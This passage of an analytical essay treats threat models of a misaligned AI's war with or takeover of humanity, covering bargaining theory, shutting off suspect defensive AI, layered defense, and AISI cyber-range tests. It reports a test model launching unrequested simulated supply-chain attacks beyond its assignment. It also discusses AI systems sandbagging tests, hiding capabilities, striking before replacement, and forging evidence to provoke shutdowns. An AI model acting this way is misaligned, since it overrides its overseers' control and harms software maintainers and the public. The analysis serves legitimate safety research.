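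Davidson was less worried about a lead of six months, because he expects an AI takeover to require physical infrastructure that takes years to build. That delay helps the defenders only if it holds up the attack more than it holds up their own preparations. Suppose they design a countermeasure six months after the attacker designs its weapon, and then need a year to install it everywhere. If the attacker needs two years to build factories and robots, the defenders finish six months early, but if it needs only three months to make a pathogen, they finish fifteen months late.

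A leader could also use its advantage to keep rivals from catching up. Kokotajlo expects the strongest AI companies to buy, absorb or outcompete the others, leaving no independent defender by the time anyone needed one. Finnveden suggested that a government could at least buy its military AI from several suppliers. Kokotajlo agreed that it could, but predicted that the United States would not, because doing so would slow it down in a race with China and because officials would already trust the leading system.

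### Switching off the defenders

In a crisis, people might disable the defensive AI themselves. If one AI system has just attacked, the operators of similar systems will wonder whether theirs is about to do the same. They may have only hours to decide, and switching everything off would seem the cautious choice.

Whether switching off a suspect defending AI is cautious depends on how well people could manage without it. Suppose they have a 30 percent chance of surviving the attack unaided, 80 percent with a trustworthy AI, and 10 percent with an AI that secretly works for the attacker. They should keep the AI running unless they think it is more than about 71 percent likely to be treacherous. If their unaided chance is 60 percent, that threshold falls to about 29 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why people facing a far superior attacker might sensibly rely on a system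 they do not fully trust. Against an early attack by a weaker AI, they can require more confidence that the system is trustworthy.

An attacker could exploit these doubts to get a loyal defensive system shut down. It might forge messages that make the system look like a conspirator, or stage a minor incident with a copy of the same model. The system could not protect itself by refusing to shut down, because it would then be out of its operators' control. The off switch protects people from a defender that betrays them, but it also lets an attacker remove a loyal one by fooling whoever controls the switch.

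Operators could suspend only the AI systems that make plans and give orders, and keep running narrower ones whose results people can check, such as programs that sequence viruses or test software repairs. They could also decide beforehand what evidence would justify a shutdown and who could order it. If engineers regularly practised running the power grid and the telephone network without AI, a shutdown would do less harm, and an attacker would gain less by provoking one.

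## The view that humans and an AI could bargain instead of fight

The previous three views concern who would win a war between humans and a misaligned AI. A fourth starts from the question of why the two sides would fight at all, since war would destroy things both could use. Most disputes between states end in a settlement, even when the states dislike each other and want the same land. An AI with goals that people reject might also prefer a settlement to a war it could lose.

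This view requires only that each side wants as much as it can get and can rely on the other to keep a deal. The two sides don't need goodwill or shared values. Most of the difficulty is in making sure that each side can rely on the other.

### The price of fighting

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) set out the standard model of such bargaining to explain wars between states. In a simple example, two people can keep $100 if they agree on how to divide it. If they can't agree, each can pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is then worth $30 to each on average (half of $100, minus $20). Any division from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 gives both of them more. An explanation of a war therefore has to show why the two sides missed a deal that would have given both of them more, not just that each expected to gain from fighting.

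The philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) applies this model to humans and AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* He considers AI systems that have roughly human-level power, can plan around what others will do, and have goals that conflict with people's. A single system, many copies of one system or a loose alliance could fight without a government, and the war might look more like a guerrilla campaign inside a country than a war between states.

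Let p be the AI's chance of winning and d the fraction of the prize that war destroys. War is then worth p(1 − d) to the AI and (1 − p)(1 − d) to the humans. With an even chance of victory and a fifth of the prize destroyed, that is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for each side. The AI will accept any share of at least 0.4. The humans also want at least 0.4, so they can let the AI have at most 0.6. In general, both sides prefer peace if the AI's share lies between

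p(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).

The gap between these limits is always d, because a deal saves the share that war would destroy. Goldstein gives the upper limit as (1 − p)(1 − d), but that is the smallest share the humans would accept for themselves, not the largest they would concede. At even odds with d = 0.2, his formula allows only one division, 0.4, when the range should run from 0.4 to 0.6. The error doesn't affect his argument, which requires only that some acceptable division exists.

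In this model, cost ratios, resources and skill all affect the outcome through p, the probability of winning. An AI with a 70 percent chance of winning can demand a larger share, between 56 and 76 percent of the prize, but its strength alone gives neither side a reason to fight.

Fearon assumes that neither side likes to gamble and that the prize can be divided. An AI might break both assumptions. If it valued only complete control, for example, no partial share would satisfy it. But Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that the two sides could still do better than war by tossing a coin for the whole prize, since each would have the same even chance and nothing would be destroyed. The loser of the toss, however, would still have its weapons and no reason to hand everything over, so even when a prize can't be divided, the obstacle to peace is a lack of trust.

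### Disagreement about who would win

The first of Goldstein's three causes of war is disagreement about the odds. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of the prize, and the humans think they have a 70 percent chance of winning while the AI thinks it has a 60 percent chance. The humans then want at least 0.56 of the prize and the AI at least 0.48, which adds up to more than the whole prize. With this much destruction, no deal is possible if the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 125 percent. A more destructive war leaves room for more disagreement. If it destroyed half of the prize, two sides that were both certain of victory could still settle for equal shares, though neither would accept less.

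Goldstein gives many reasons why the odds would be hard to judge. People would have no earlier wars of this kind to learn from, and they cannot work out the chances of military victory from scores on AI tests. Weapons that kill people may not damage machines. Engineers cannot read an AI system's plans from its inner workings, and these systems often behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar situations.

However, two sides can be equally uncertain and agree on even odds. Goldstein therefore adds reasons to expect disagreement. For example, AI systems and people may interpret the same evidence differently. Many people may also refuse to believe that an AI could be anything but an obedient tool. An official who saw AI this way would put the human chance of winning at 100 percent and see nobody to bargain with.

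Ignorance doesn't fully explain a war either, since the two sides could tell each other what they know. Fearon argues that they often have good reasons not to. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russia's leaders were almost sure they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better information about both armies, but the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japanese claims, and explaining the plan of attack could have ruined it.

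An AI that relied on software flaws unknown to anyone else would have the same problem. It could prove its strength by revealing the flaws, but people would then fix them. The AI would also face a risk that Japan did not, because making any demand would reveal to its operators that it was misaligned, and they might switch it off instead of negotiating.

Baliga and Sjöström (2024) report in *Causes of War*, a survey of the theory, that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when each side has private information about its strength, even if both can sign a binding treaty. A weak side would gain by posing as a strong one, so a strong side can get better terms only by taking a risk of war that a weak side would avoid. But if both sides know the odds of winning and hide only how much they would mind fighting, a mediator can guarantee peace by dividing the prize in proportion to their strength.

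To reduce disagreement, Goldstein recommends better tests of the abilities that matter in war, more research into how AI systems work internally, and war games that include AI. These would probably reduce overconfidence, but better information does not always make peace more likely. Powell notes that in the 1930s Britain made concessions to Hitler while it was unsure what he wanted, and became more willing to fight as it found out. Similarly, a reliable test might convince a government that an AI would soon be too strong to restrain.

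### Ten rounds with a growing AI

Goldstein's second cause of war is a power shift. Even if both sides know the current odds of winning exactly, they may fight because those odds are about to change.

Suppose the prize is worth 1 in each of ten rounds. A war in the first round settles who gets it in all ten, but destroys a fifth of its value in each round. The AI has a 50 percent chance of winning a war fought in round one and a 90 percent chance of winning one fought later. If the humans fight in round one, their expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4.0.

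If the humans keep the peace, the AI can give them at most the whole prize, worth 1, in round one. From round two, war is worth only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 a round to the humans, so the AI has no need to concede more than that. Nine such rounds add 0.72, for a total of 1.72. The humans do better to attack immediately, because war then leaves each side with 4.0 on average. An equal division would have given each side 5.0.

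This calculation assumes that the two sides value later rounds as much as the first, that war settles the matter permanently, and that the humans know how much stronger the AI is about to become. It also assumes that the AI gets all the gains from avoiding war in later rounds. If the humans got them instead, they could give the AI only what it would expect from war, 0.72 a round, and keep 0.28 for themselves. The table shows what peace is worth to the humans under each assumption, compared with 4.0 for an immediate war.

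| AI's chance of winning from round two | Peace if the AI bargains better | Peace if the humans bargain better |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.60 | 6.40 |
| 60% | 3.88 | 5.68 |
| 75% | 2.80 | 4.60 |
| 90% | 1.72 | 3.52 |

In the last row, the humans prefer war even to the best terms they could hope for. Powell gives a general rule for a contest with no final round, in which both sides care almost as much about the future as about the present. The declining side fights if the rise in its rival's chance of winning, multiplied by (1 − d), is greater than d. Here d is 0.2 and the product is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so the humans fight. With the same d, any sudden rise of more than 25 percentage points would lead to war. If war destroyed half of the prize, no rise would be large enough to make the declining side fight.

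A credible promise would remove the reason for this war. If the AI could bind itself to take only half of the prize in every round, both sides would get 5.0 and neither would want to fight. But in round two the AI could expect 0.72 a round from war, so it would have no selfish reason to settle for 0.5. The humans can foresee this in round one without thinking that the AI is hostile or a liar. Fearon stresses that the declining side in such a war fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it expects no later attack.

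### Sudden growth and gradual growth

The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. Suppose the AI's chance of winning rises by only 5 percentage points a round, from 50 percent in round one to 90 percent in round nine. The AI can now keep the peace by giving the humans 76 percent of the prize in round one, 68 percent in round two, and so on down to 8 percent in the last two rounds. These shares add up to 4.0, which is what the humans could expect from fighting at the start. They would also gain nothing by going to war in any later round.

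Goldstein therefore considers sudden jumps in ability the most dangerous. He expects AI systems to grow more powerful because developers keep training them with more data and computing power, and he thinks new abilities may appear abruptly. AI systems that improve other AI systems could speed up this growth. He has a good case that capability will rise, but power in the model means the chance of winning, which also depends on what the humans have. If defensive AI improved at the same pace, the misaligned system could become far more capable with little change in its chance of winning.

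Gradual growth can also lead to a peace that is very bad for humans. In the example, humans never have a reason to fight, yet they end up with 8 percent of the prize, so avoiding war falls far short of keeping control.

A preventive war is one that a declining side starts before its rival becomes too strong. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 for a similar reason. In 1914, German leaders feared the growth of Russia's army, and Fearon notes that Russia could not have credibly promised to restrain itself in the Balkans once it was stronger. He doesn't think this fear was enough to cause the war, but it made Germany much more willing to risk one.

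For humans, the equivalent of a preventive war would be to shut an AI down while they still could. The AI might expect this and attack first, or hide its capabilities. It might also see itself as the declining side. Kaj Sotala argues that an AI could attack despite poor odds because its developers will probably replace it soon. Humans could therefore fear the growth of AI in general while each AI feared its successor, and both would have a reason to act early.

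### Bargains that change the balance

Sometimes what two sides are arguing about is itself a source of power. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands from Finland, apparently because he thought he needed them to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they could not trust him not to use the islands to press for more, and a costly war followed.

Goldstein expects the same problem to arise over whether an AI may improve itself and whether people may keep a switch that turns it off. An AI that accepts an off switch weakens its position in every later negotiation, as do people who allow self-improvement. He sees no obvious compromise, since even limited self-improvement shifts some power to the AI.

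Bargaining may still be possible when concessions make one side stronger. Powell describes a result of Fearon's in which two states bargain over land that strengthens its owner. They never fight, as long as small concessions change the odds of winning only slightly. War becomes possible when one concession causes a sudden jump in those odds, and in Powell's version the jump has to be fairly large. Humans and an AI might therefore be able to negotiate limited self-improvement a little at a time, if people could measure its effects. An off switch is harder to divide. An agreement could cover only some data centres, but an AI with even one safe copy might have little to fear from the switch.

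### Landmarks that limit a war

Goldstein's third cause explains why a war might escalate once it has started. Enemies often stop short of total war, in which each side tries to disable the other completely. In his example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one limits it, that side gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side does best by matching the other, so it should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same.

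Enemies form that expectation by relying on what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, landmarks that both sides recognise without discussing them. If two people try to pick the same number above zero without talking, both tend to choose 1. In war, the landmarks include coastlines, borders, and the lines between soldiers and civilians and between nuclear and ordinary weapons. China and the United States fought each other in Korea but did not attack each other's territory.

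Limits on how a war is fought work best when both sides have something similar to lose. Goldstein points out that an AI may have no civilians, cities or land, so people could not offer to spare its civilians in return for their own. Some data centres may be in human cities, so an attack on the AI could kill many people. Biological weapons would threaten only humans. Even simple retaliation in kind is hard when neither side can tell which of its own actions would be equivalent to the other's.

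Fearon doubted that two states would have much trouble with this kind of problem, because they could talk to each other. Humans and an AI could talk too, and an AI trained on human writing would know the usual landmarks. The two sides could also invent new ones. Goldstein borrows an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, who suggested publishing price lists for acts of war. For each human city, a list might name a computing cluster that people would destroy if the AI destroyed the city.

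Missing focal points are therefore the weakest of the three causes. But talking helps only if each side believes the other, and a promise to spare cities is no easier to trust than a promise to share what they are fighting over. A list of penalties for each violation also fails if the AI has so many spare copies that losing a computing cluster hardly matters to it.

### When the AI is far stronger

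In the bargaining model, people get a share because they can threaten a damaging war. As the AI gets stronger, people become less likely to win, and the war would probably do less damage to the AI. The table uses invented damage figures to show how small the human share can become.

| AI's chance of winning | Share of the prize that war destroys | Humans' share in a deal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% to 60% |
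| 90% | 10% | 9% to 19% |
| 99% | 1% | 1% to 2% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% to 0.2% |

A deal is possible in every row, but in the last row it is worth almost nothing. People also need a minimum of land, food and breathable air, and a tenth of a percent of the world's resources would not keep eight billion of them alive. Goldstein excludes such cases. He writes that models of strategic conflict do not apply to people who step on anthills, and he limits his analysis to the wide middle range in which an AI would face hard choices about how to treat humanity.

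*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) uses another bargaining model to suggest that an AI might not have to treat people well even if it still needed them. In the model, if the AI doesn't care about people and has strong bargaining power, they end up below the baseline even when the AI depends on them completely. The AI's need for them makes cooperation valuable, but it doesn't determine who gets most of that value.

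The bargaining view is most useful when humans and the AI are close to equal in power, where it offers an explanation of how both could survive. It explains less when one side is clearly stronger, and almost nothing when one side is overwhelmingly stronger. It also assumes that the AI's goals are stable enough to bargain over, and some misaligned systems might be unable to keep an agreement.

### Limits on growth

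Because power shifts are dangerous, Goldstein proposes slowing the growth of AI capability and preventing AI systems from improving other AI systems. In the ten-round example, keeping the AI's chance of winning below about 58 percent would make peace worthwhile for the humans even if the AI bargained better in every later round.

The AI itself might accept a limit on its power. Fearon observes that a rising state can gain by giving up some of its new strength, because that removes its rival's reason to attack. European powers that won territory sometimes let others make compensating gains for the same reason.

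But a limit on AI capability would have to bind every developer, including those who expected to profit by breaking it, and nobody knows how to convert a cap on capability into a cap on the chance of winning a war. Inspectors would also need ways to check what an AI can do. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which deals with states that might attack a rival to stop it from getting powerful AI, lists verifying claims about AI systems among the unsolved technical problems. It also suggests writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that developers train their systems to follow. But existing training methods sometimes fail to produce the behavior developers intend, as the paper warns, and they have already failed at least once if the AI is misaligned.

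### Land and votes

Other proposals would make AI systems more like the opponents people are used to. Goldstein suggests giving them their own territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that a dispute could centre on a border. They could also have bodies, which would give them more to lose. People could threaten the territory, but the AI systems could also use it as a base for factories and power plants.

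Baliga and Sjöström call the general problem Ethelred's trap, after the English king who paid Danish invaders to leave him alone. If wealth is power, a payment meant to satisfy a rival makes the rival more dangerous, and the rival can then demand more. A series of small, short-term deals may avoid the trap if power grows smoothly with wealth, they add, but a payment as large as a continent would not be such a deal.

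Goldstein also proposes letting AI systems take part in democratic politics, either as citizens of existing countries or in a democratic state of their own. He relies on the finding that democracies almost never go to war with each other. That record comes entirely from human societies, and an AI electorate could differ. Holden Karnofsky's estimate of several hundred million copies of one system exceeds the number of voters in most countries. If every copy had a vote and they all wanted the same thing, an election would give them power without a fight. Giving each type of system one vote would reduce this problem, but people would then have to decide which systems counted as different.

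Some of Goldstein's proposals conflict with each other. To make an AI uprising less likely, he would build AI systems with varied designs and loyalties to different countries, so that they would struggle to act together. But a peace agreement requires someone who can speak for the other side and make it comply, so the more divided the AI systems are, the less a deal with any of them is worth.

### Property, contracts and lawsuits

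Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib have developed a proposal based on trade. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that misaligned AI systems with human-level abilities would by default be in strategic competition with people. They model this competition as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does.

Suppose each side gets 3 from peace and 1 from war, while a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5 and leaves it with 0. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, since it gets 5 instead of 3 if the other is peaceful and 1 instead of 0 if the other attacks. Both therefore attack and get 1 each, although peace would have given them 3 each. In a related game, *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) finds that peace is an equilibrium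 only if the AI's incentive to confront people is negative, meaning that it prefers not to confront them.

Salib and Goldstein would change these incentives by giving AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as companies can. They argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that a right not to suffer needless harm, like the one some animals have, would do little for human safety. Economic rights would let people and AI systems make many small trades over a long period. They argue that the gains from this trade would far exceed the gains from war, which would discourage conflict much as trade between countries tends to keep them at peace.

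In the example, an AI would get more from living beside people than from taking everything they have only if trade added more than 2 to the value of peace. Even then, each side would attack if it expected the other to, but peace would be stable once each trusted the other to keep it.

Repeated trade can secure peace only if the gains are large enough that a side able to permanently eliminate the other prefers not to. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. However long they expect to live side by side, neither can punish a betrayal that kills him. States are in the same position when striking first gives a large advantage.

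An AI that prefers trade to conflict may not always do so. It has most to gain from trade while people can do things that it can't, such as repairing power lines or running chip factories. As robots take over this work, people will have less to sell, but their land and electricity will be as useful to the AI as before. Property rights would also let an AI accumulate wealth legally, and courts could enforce its contracts only while it was too weak to ignore their rulings. The proposal therefore gives good protection to an AI that fears people, but much less to people once the AI is stronger than they are and no longer needs their work.

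### Peace as a political problem

In *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, Totschnig (2023) argues that writers on AI risk have focused on systems that carry out a task in an unexpected and disastrous way, and have neglected the possibility that an AI would see people as a threat to its existence and deliberately try to eliminate them. On this view, the main problem is how to live peacefully with another intelligent agent when each side can hurt the other, and trying to control the AI could provoke the disaster it was meant to prevent.

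Threats can backfire, because an AI that believes people will destry it whatever it does has nothing to gain by restraint. But people are likely to be strongest early on, and in the ten-round example, those who give up their advantage in round one have to depend on whatever the AI concedes later. Mutual vulnerability is also temporary if the AI keeps gaining power. A settlement would need to keep people able to hurt the AI, or give the AI a reason to keep its word once they no longer could.

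### Deals with an AI that is still too weak to win

People might do better to bargain with a misaligned AI before it has a good chance of taking over. Sotala's reasoning suggests how much they could offer. Suppose an AI that expects its developers to replace it has a 20 percent chance of success today, and war would destroy a fifth of the prize. On average, an attack would then leave the AI with 16 percent of the original prize and the humans with 64 percent, so both would do better with any deal that gives the AI between 16 and 36 percent. If its chance of success were only 1 percent, the AI would accept less than 1 percent of the prize.

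In return, the AI could disclose its goals, help people test their defenses, or report other systems planning to attack. Tom Davidson has asked why misaligned systems would all side with each other. The answer depends partly on whether people could make such an offer and be believed.

Here the commitment problem is reversed. The AI is about to lose what little power it has, so the humans would be the ones tempted to break the deal. Powell describes the general problem, in which a side that expects to grow stronger has to promise its rival a share of the future, but the rival knows that the promise may be broken once power shifts. A company could make its promises harder to break by placing money with an independent trustee, signing a contract that a court would enforce, or building a record of keeping its word to earlier systems. Economic rights for AI could be more useful here than against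 a powerful AI, because courts could still enforce them.

Paying for restraint encourages threats, however. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that the ability to make credible commitments, which often helps parties cooperate, can also enable extortion and brinkmanship. If developers paid any AI that claimed it could do great harm, every AI would have a reason to make the claim, and developers could not easily tell which were bluffing. It would be safer to pay for information that people can check, such as evidence that another system has sabotaged its work.

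A deal would also bind only the AI that made it. The next system might have different goals and a much better chance of winning, and people would have to negotiate with it from a weaker position.

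## Whether one successful attack is enough

What people could get in a bargain with the AI depends on its chance of winning a war. Many people argue that this chance is high because a defender has to succeed everywhere, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. The Irish Republican Army made this point to Margaret Thatcher in 1984, after its bomb in a Brighton hotel failed to kill her. It told her that it had to be lucky only once, while she would have to be lucky always. It never did kill her. The arithmetic behind the argument is correct but incomplete.

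### Ten areas and ten steps

Suppose people have to defend ten areas, such as banks, power grids and laboratories, and have a 95 percent chance of holding each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of holding all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent, so the attacker has about a 40 percent chance of getting through somewhere.

But an attack on any one area usually takes several steps. An intruder may have to get through a firewall, install software without alerting the antivirus program, and then send out data without setting off an alarm. Lohn lists this among the arguments for defense, since a mistake at any step could ruin the attack. If an attack needs ten steps and each succeeds 80 percent of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 11 percent of the time (0.8^10).

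Some attacks need far fewer steps. Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, let attackers read other people's private data straight from a server. Websites had to let users connect to those servers, so few other defenses stood in the way.

### Trying again

The 11 percent figure assumes that the attacker gets one try at each step. If it can repeat a failed step without penalty, its chance of success rises quickly.

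| Tries allowed at each step | Chance of getting past one step | Chance of getting past all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 11% |
| 2 | 96% | 66% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 92% |

Much therefore depends on how likely a failed attack is to get the attacker caught. Suppose the attacker gets one try at each step but can repeat the whole attack until it either succeeds or is caught and locked out for good. If failures never lead to capture, it will eventually succeed. If each failed attack carries a 10 percent risk of capture, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is 55 percent. That chance falls to 29 percent at a 30 percent risk and 19 percent at a 50 percent risk.

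Defenders can make failure more harmful to the attacker. Lohn points out that each attempt may reveal the attacker's methods and equipment, and that more attempts give defenders more chances to notice. Defenders can also slow an intruder down by locking an account after several wrong passwords, or by making large file transfers wait for a person's approval. These delays annoy legitimate users, so organisations tend to accept them only when they take the threat seriously.

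An AI posing as a loyal assistant has a lot to lose from a visible failure, because its plan depends on people's trust. An AI that people already know to be hostile has less reason to be careful.

### Why the steps are not independent

Both calculations multiply probabilities, which is correct only if the outcome in one area or step doesn't change the odds in another. If instead all ten areas hold or fail together, the chance of holding them all rises from 60 to 95 percent. But if all ten steps of the attack succeed or fail together, the chance that it works rises from 11 to 80 percent. Shared weaknesses therefore do the most damage to layered defenses, which people build because they expect some layers to fail.

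Even defenses that have nothing technical in common would tend to fail together against a superhuman AI, because the same ability would help it past all of them. Suppose people don't know how capable the AI is, and it is equally likely to get past 99 percent of steps or 61 percent. The average is still 80 percent, but the ten-step attack now works 46 percent of the time, and ten more steps would reduce that only to 41 percent. If the steps were independent, ten more would reduce the attacker's chance from 11 percent to about 1 percent. Extra layers therefore protect well against bad luck, but much less well against an AI that is more capable than people thought.

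A capable attacker can also choose where to strike. Suppose people have a 99 percent chance of holding each of nine areas and a 60 percent chance of holding the tenth. An attacker that picks an area at random gets in about 5 percent of the time, while one that knows which area is weak gets in 40 percent of the time.

In Lohn's example, a strong defensive AI finds and fixes a million flaws, and a weaker attacking AI finds only a thousand. The attacker needs just one that the defender missed. If the two search independently, and the defender has fixed each of the attacker's thousand flaws with 99.9 percent probability, the attacker still has a 63 percent chance of finding a way in. But if the stronger system finds everything the weaker one does, the attacker has no way in. When the attacker is the stronger system, as in the earlier example of 100 flaws plus ten that only the AI could see, the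 defender always misses something.

Attackers can also create links between targets. In a supply-chain attack, they corrupt software that many organisations use, so one success can give them access to many targets. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with the company's cyber filters switched off, completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of simulation runs. Nobody had asked it to, and the targets were outside its assignment. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent of runs. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the simulated victims were the volunteers and engineers who maintain open-source software.

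That result doesn't show that Astra is more dangerous in general. Socket also describes a simulation of 54,218 tasks in which Astra was flagged for fairly serious misbehavior 34 times and Sol 73 times, although Astra searched for passwords and similar credentials more often.

### The single-domain argument

Barten and Martin apply the idea of one opening to entire domains of conflict. They start from the Swiss cheese model of safety, in which each layer of defense has holes but another layer covers them. Under what they call the single domain theorem, the whole defense fails if an attacker can win in one domain and that win is enough for a takeover. In their illustration, an AI escapes from its training environment, persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon and threatens to fire again unless people obey.

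The theorem is true almost by definition, because it applies only to fields that are "sufficient for a takeover", and there may be few of those. An AI that could break into any computer would still have to turn this access into lasting control over people who could unplug machines, and that might take persuasion, factories or weapons. Even the illustration takes at least four steps, which draw on hacking, persuasion and coercion, and people could interrupt any of them.

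The idea that one successful attack is enough can help defenders decide where to spend money. Suppose an AI has two independent routes to a takeover, with a 5 percent and a 40 percent chance of success. The total risk is 43 percent. Closing the first route reduces it only to 40 percent, while halving the chance on the second reduces it to 24 percent. Defenders tend to know most about the fields they already defend well, so they could easily spend too much on routes like the first.

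Barten and Martin also give speculative estimates for each field. They think attackers currently have a moderate advantage in computer security and a strong one in biology. They are unsure about mass persuasion and expect the balance in physical defense to depend on the situation.

### Attacks on simulated networks

The best measurements come from computer security. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges and has AI models attack them. One range, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it.

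AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of that model did better, completing The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a range called Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

If every step had to work on the first try, completing a 32-step attack 60 percent of the time would require a success rate of 98.4 percent per step. The model more likely made many mistakes and tried again. It could do so freely because these ranges had no active defenders and AISI imposed no penalty for setting off alerts.

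AISI also tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. It gives models self-contained problems, such as working out how a program functions or breaking into a website, and estimates the task length at which they succeed 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length doubled every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. At the newer rate, the length grows almost sixfold in a year.

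Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours. Only six tasks take 8 hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It also limited how much text a model could process on each task, which makes models comparable over time but understates what they can do. Removing the limit raised success rates so much that AISI could no longer calculate a task length.

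### Zero Energy

The Last Ones had flaws that its builders had arranged in a sequence for the attacker to find. AISI's next major test, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research and has no such flaws (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). AISI spent five months building it and, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

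Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the network, which the American security company SpecterOps helped build and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review for security. It had separate parts for offices, management and research. It encrypted or signed its internal traffic, ran automated protection on its computers and reserved a workstation for administrators. Each model started on an outside machine with no passwords and had to obtain a scrambled form of the research part's administrator password, which would give it control of that part.

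| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Mathur gives the run counts in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and adds that an unrelated fault ended a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen a model do this kind of original research in its earlier ranges.

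A misconfigured router made the test easier than AISI intended. It let the models disguise their connections as internal ones, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the machines on the edge of the network. AISI plans to correct this and to test attacks from both outside and inside the network. The error is also a small piece of evidence for the attacker's side, because specialists who had spent months securing a small network left an opening they did not know about.

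Other conditions favoured the models. No security team was watching, some of Windows' stronger protections were off, and the software lacked the latest patches. The network had no cloud services, which most real companies use. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were also off, though this matters less because a misaligned AI that had escaped would not be running under them.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. He thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He also said that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

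Tests on real products gave similar but less dramatic results. The security company Irregular gave models objectives to achieve against current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on the easy challenges rose from 14 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 percent with GPT-6 Astra, and on the medium challenges from 15 to 30 percent.

Attackers using AI have recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Engadget reports that the British attack disabled some of the Department for Work and Pensions' online services for days. That is serious for people who rely on benefits, but far less serious than an attacker taking control of a government.

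### How far these results carry

AISI described its findings on the Astra models as a floor, since more computing, better supporting software or human guidance might have improved the results. Failures are even harder to interpret than successes. GPT-5.6 Sol failed at Zero Energy every time, but the network was not secure against the next model. A defense that stops every current model could still be useless against a much more capable one.

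The trend in task length can't settle the matter either. It measures AI against the time human experts need, so it is undefined for tasks that no human could do. The attacks that Yudkowsky and Soares worry about most are of this kind. Extending the curve for several more years gives a rough idea of how much expert work an AI could do alone, but no information about methods that no expert has thought of.

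A misaligned model might also fail tests on purpose. If it expected a good score to bring tighter controls, it would have a reason to hide some of its ability. A more capable model could better judge which failures would look natural, so test results are least reliable for highly capable misaligned models, which are the ones people most need to know about.

But success in these tests isn't evidence of overwhelming superiority. The Astra models took hours to do something that skilled human intruders also do, and no one tried to stop them. The results do establish fairly well that defenders can't rely on a lack of known flaws to protect a network, and that an attack can cost a few hundred dollars.

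### Finding flaws and repairing them

The same abilities help defenders. In August 2025 the American defense research agency DARPA finished its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest between programs that find and repair software flaws without human help. The finalists found 54 of the organizers' planted flaws and repaired 43, taking about 45 minutes per repair on average. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied repairs for 11. They used models much weaker than those of late 2026, so this work has probably become easier.

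Once a patch exists, every affected organisation still has to install it. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws for which patches were available, and that about 8 percent were still open after a year. If writing a patch takes ten days and installing it takes 55, an AI that writes patches instantly shortens the exposure only from 65 days to 55.

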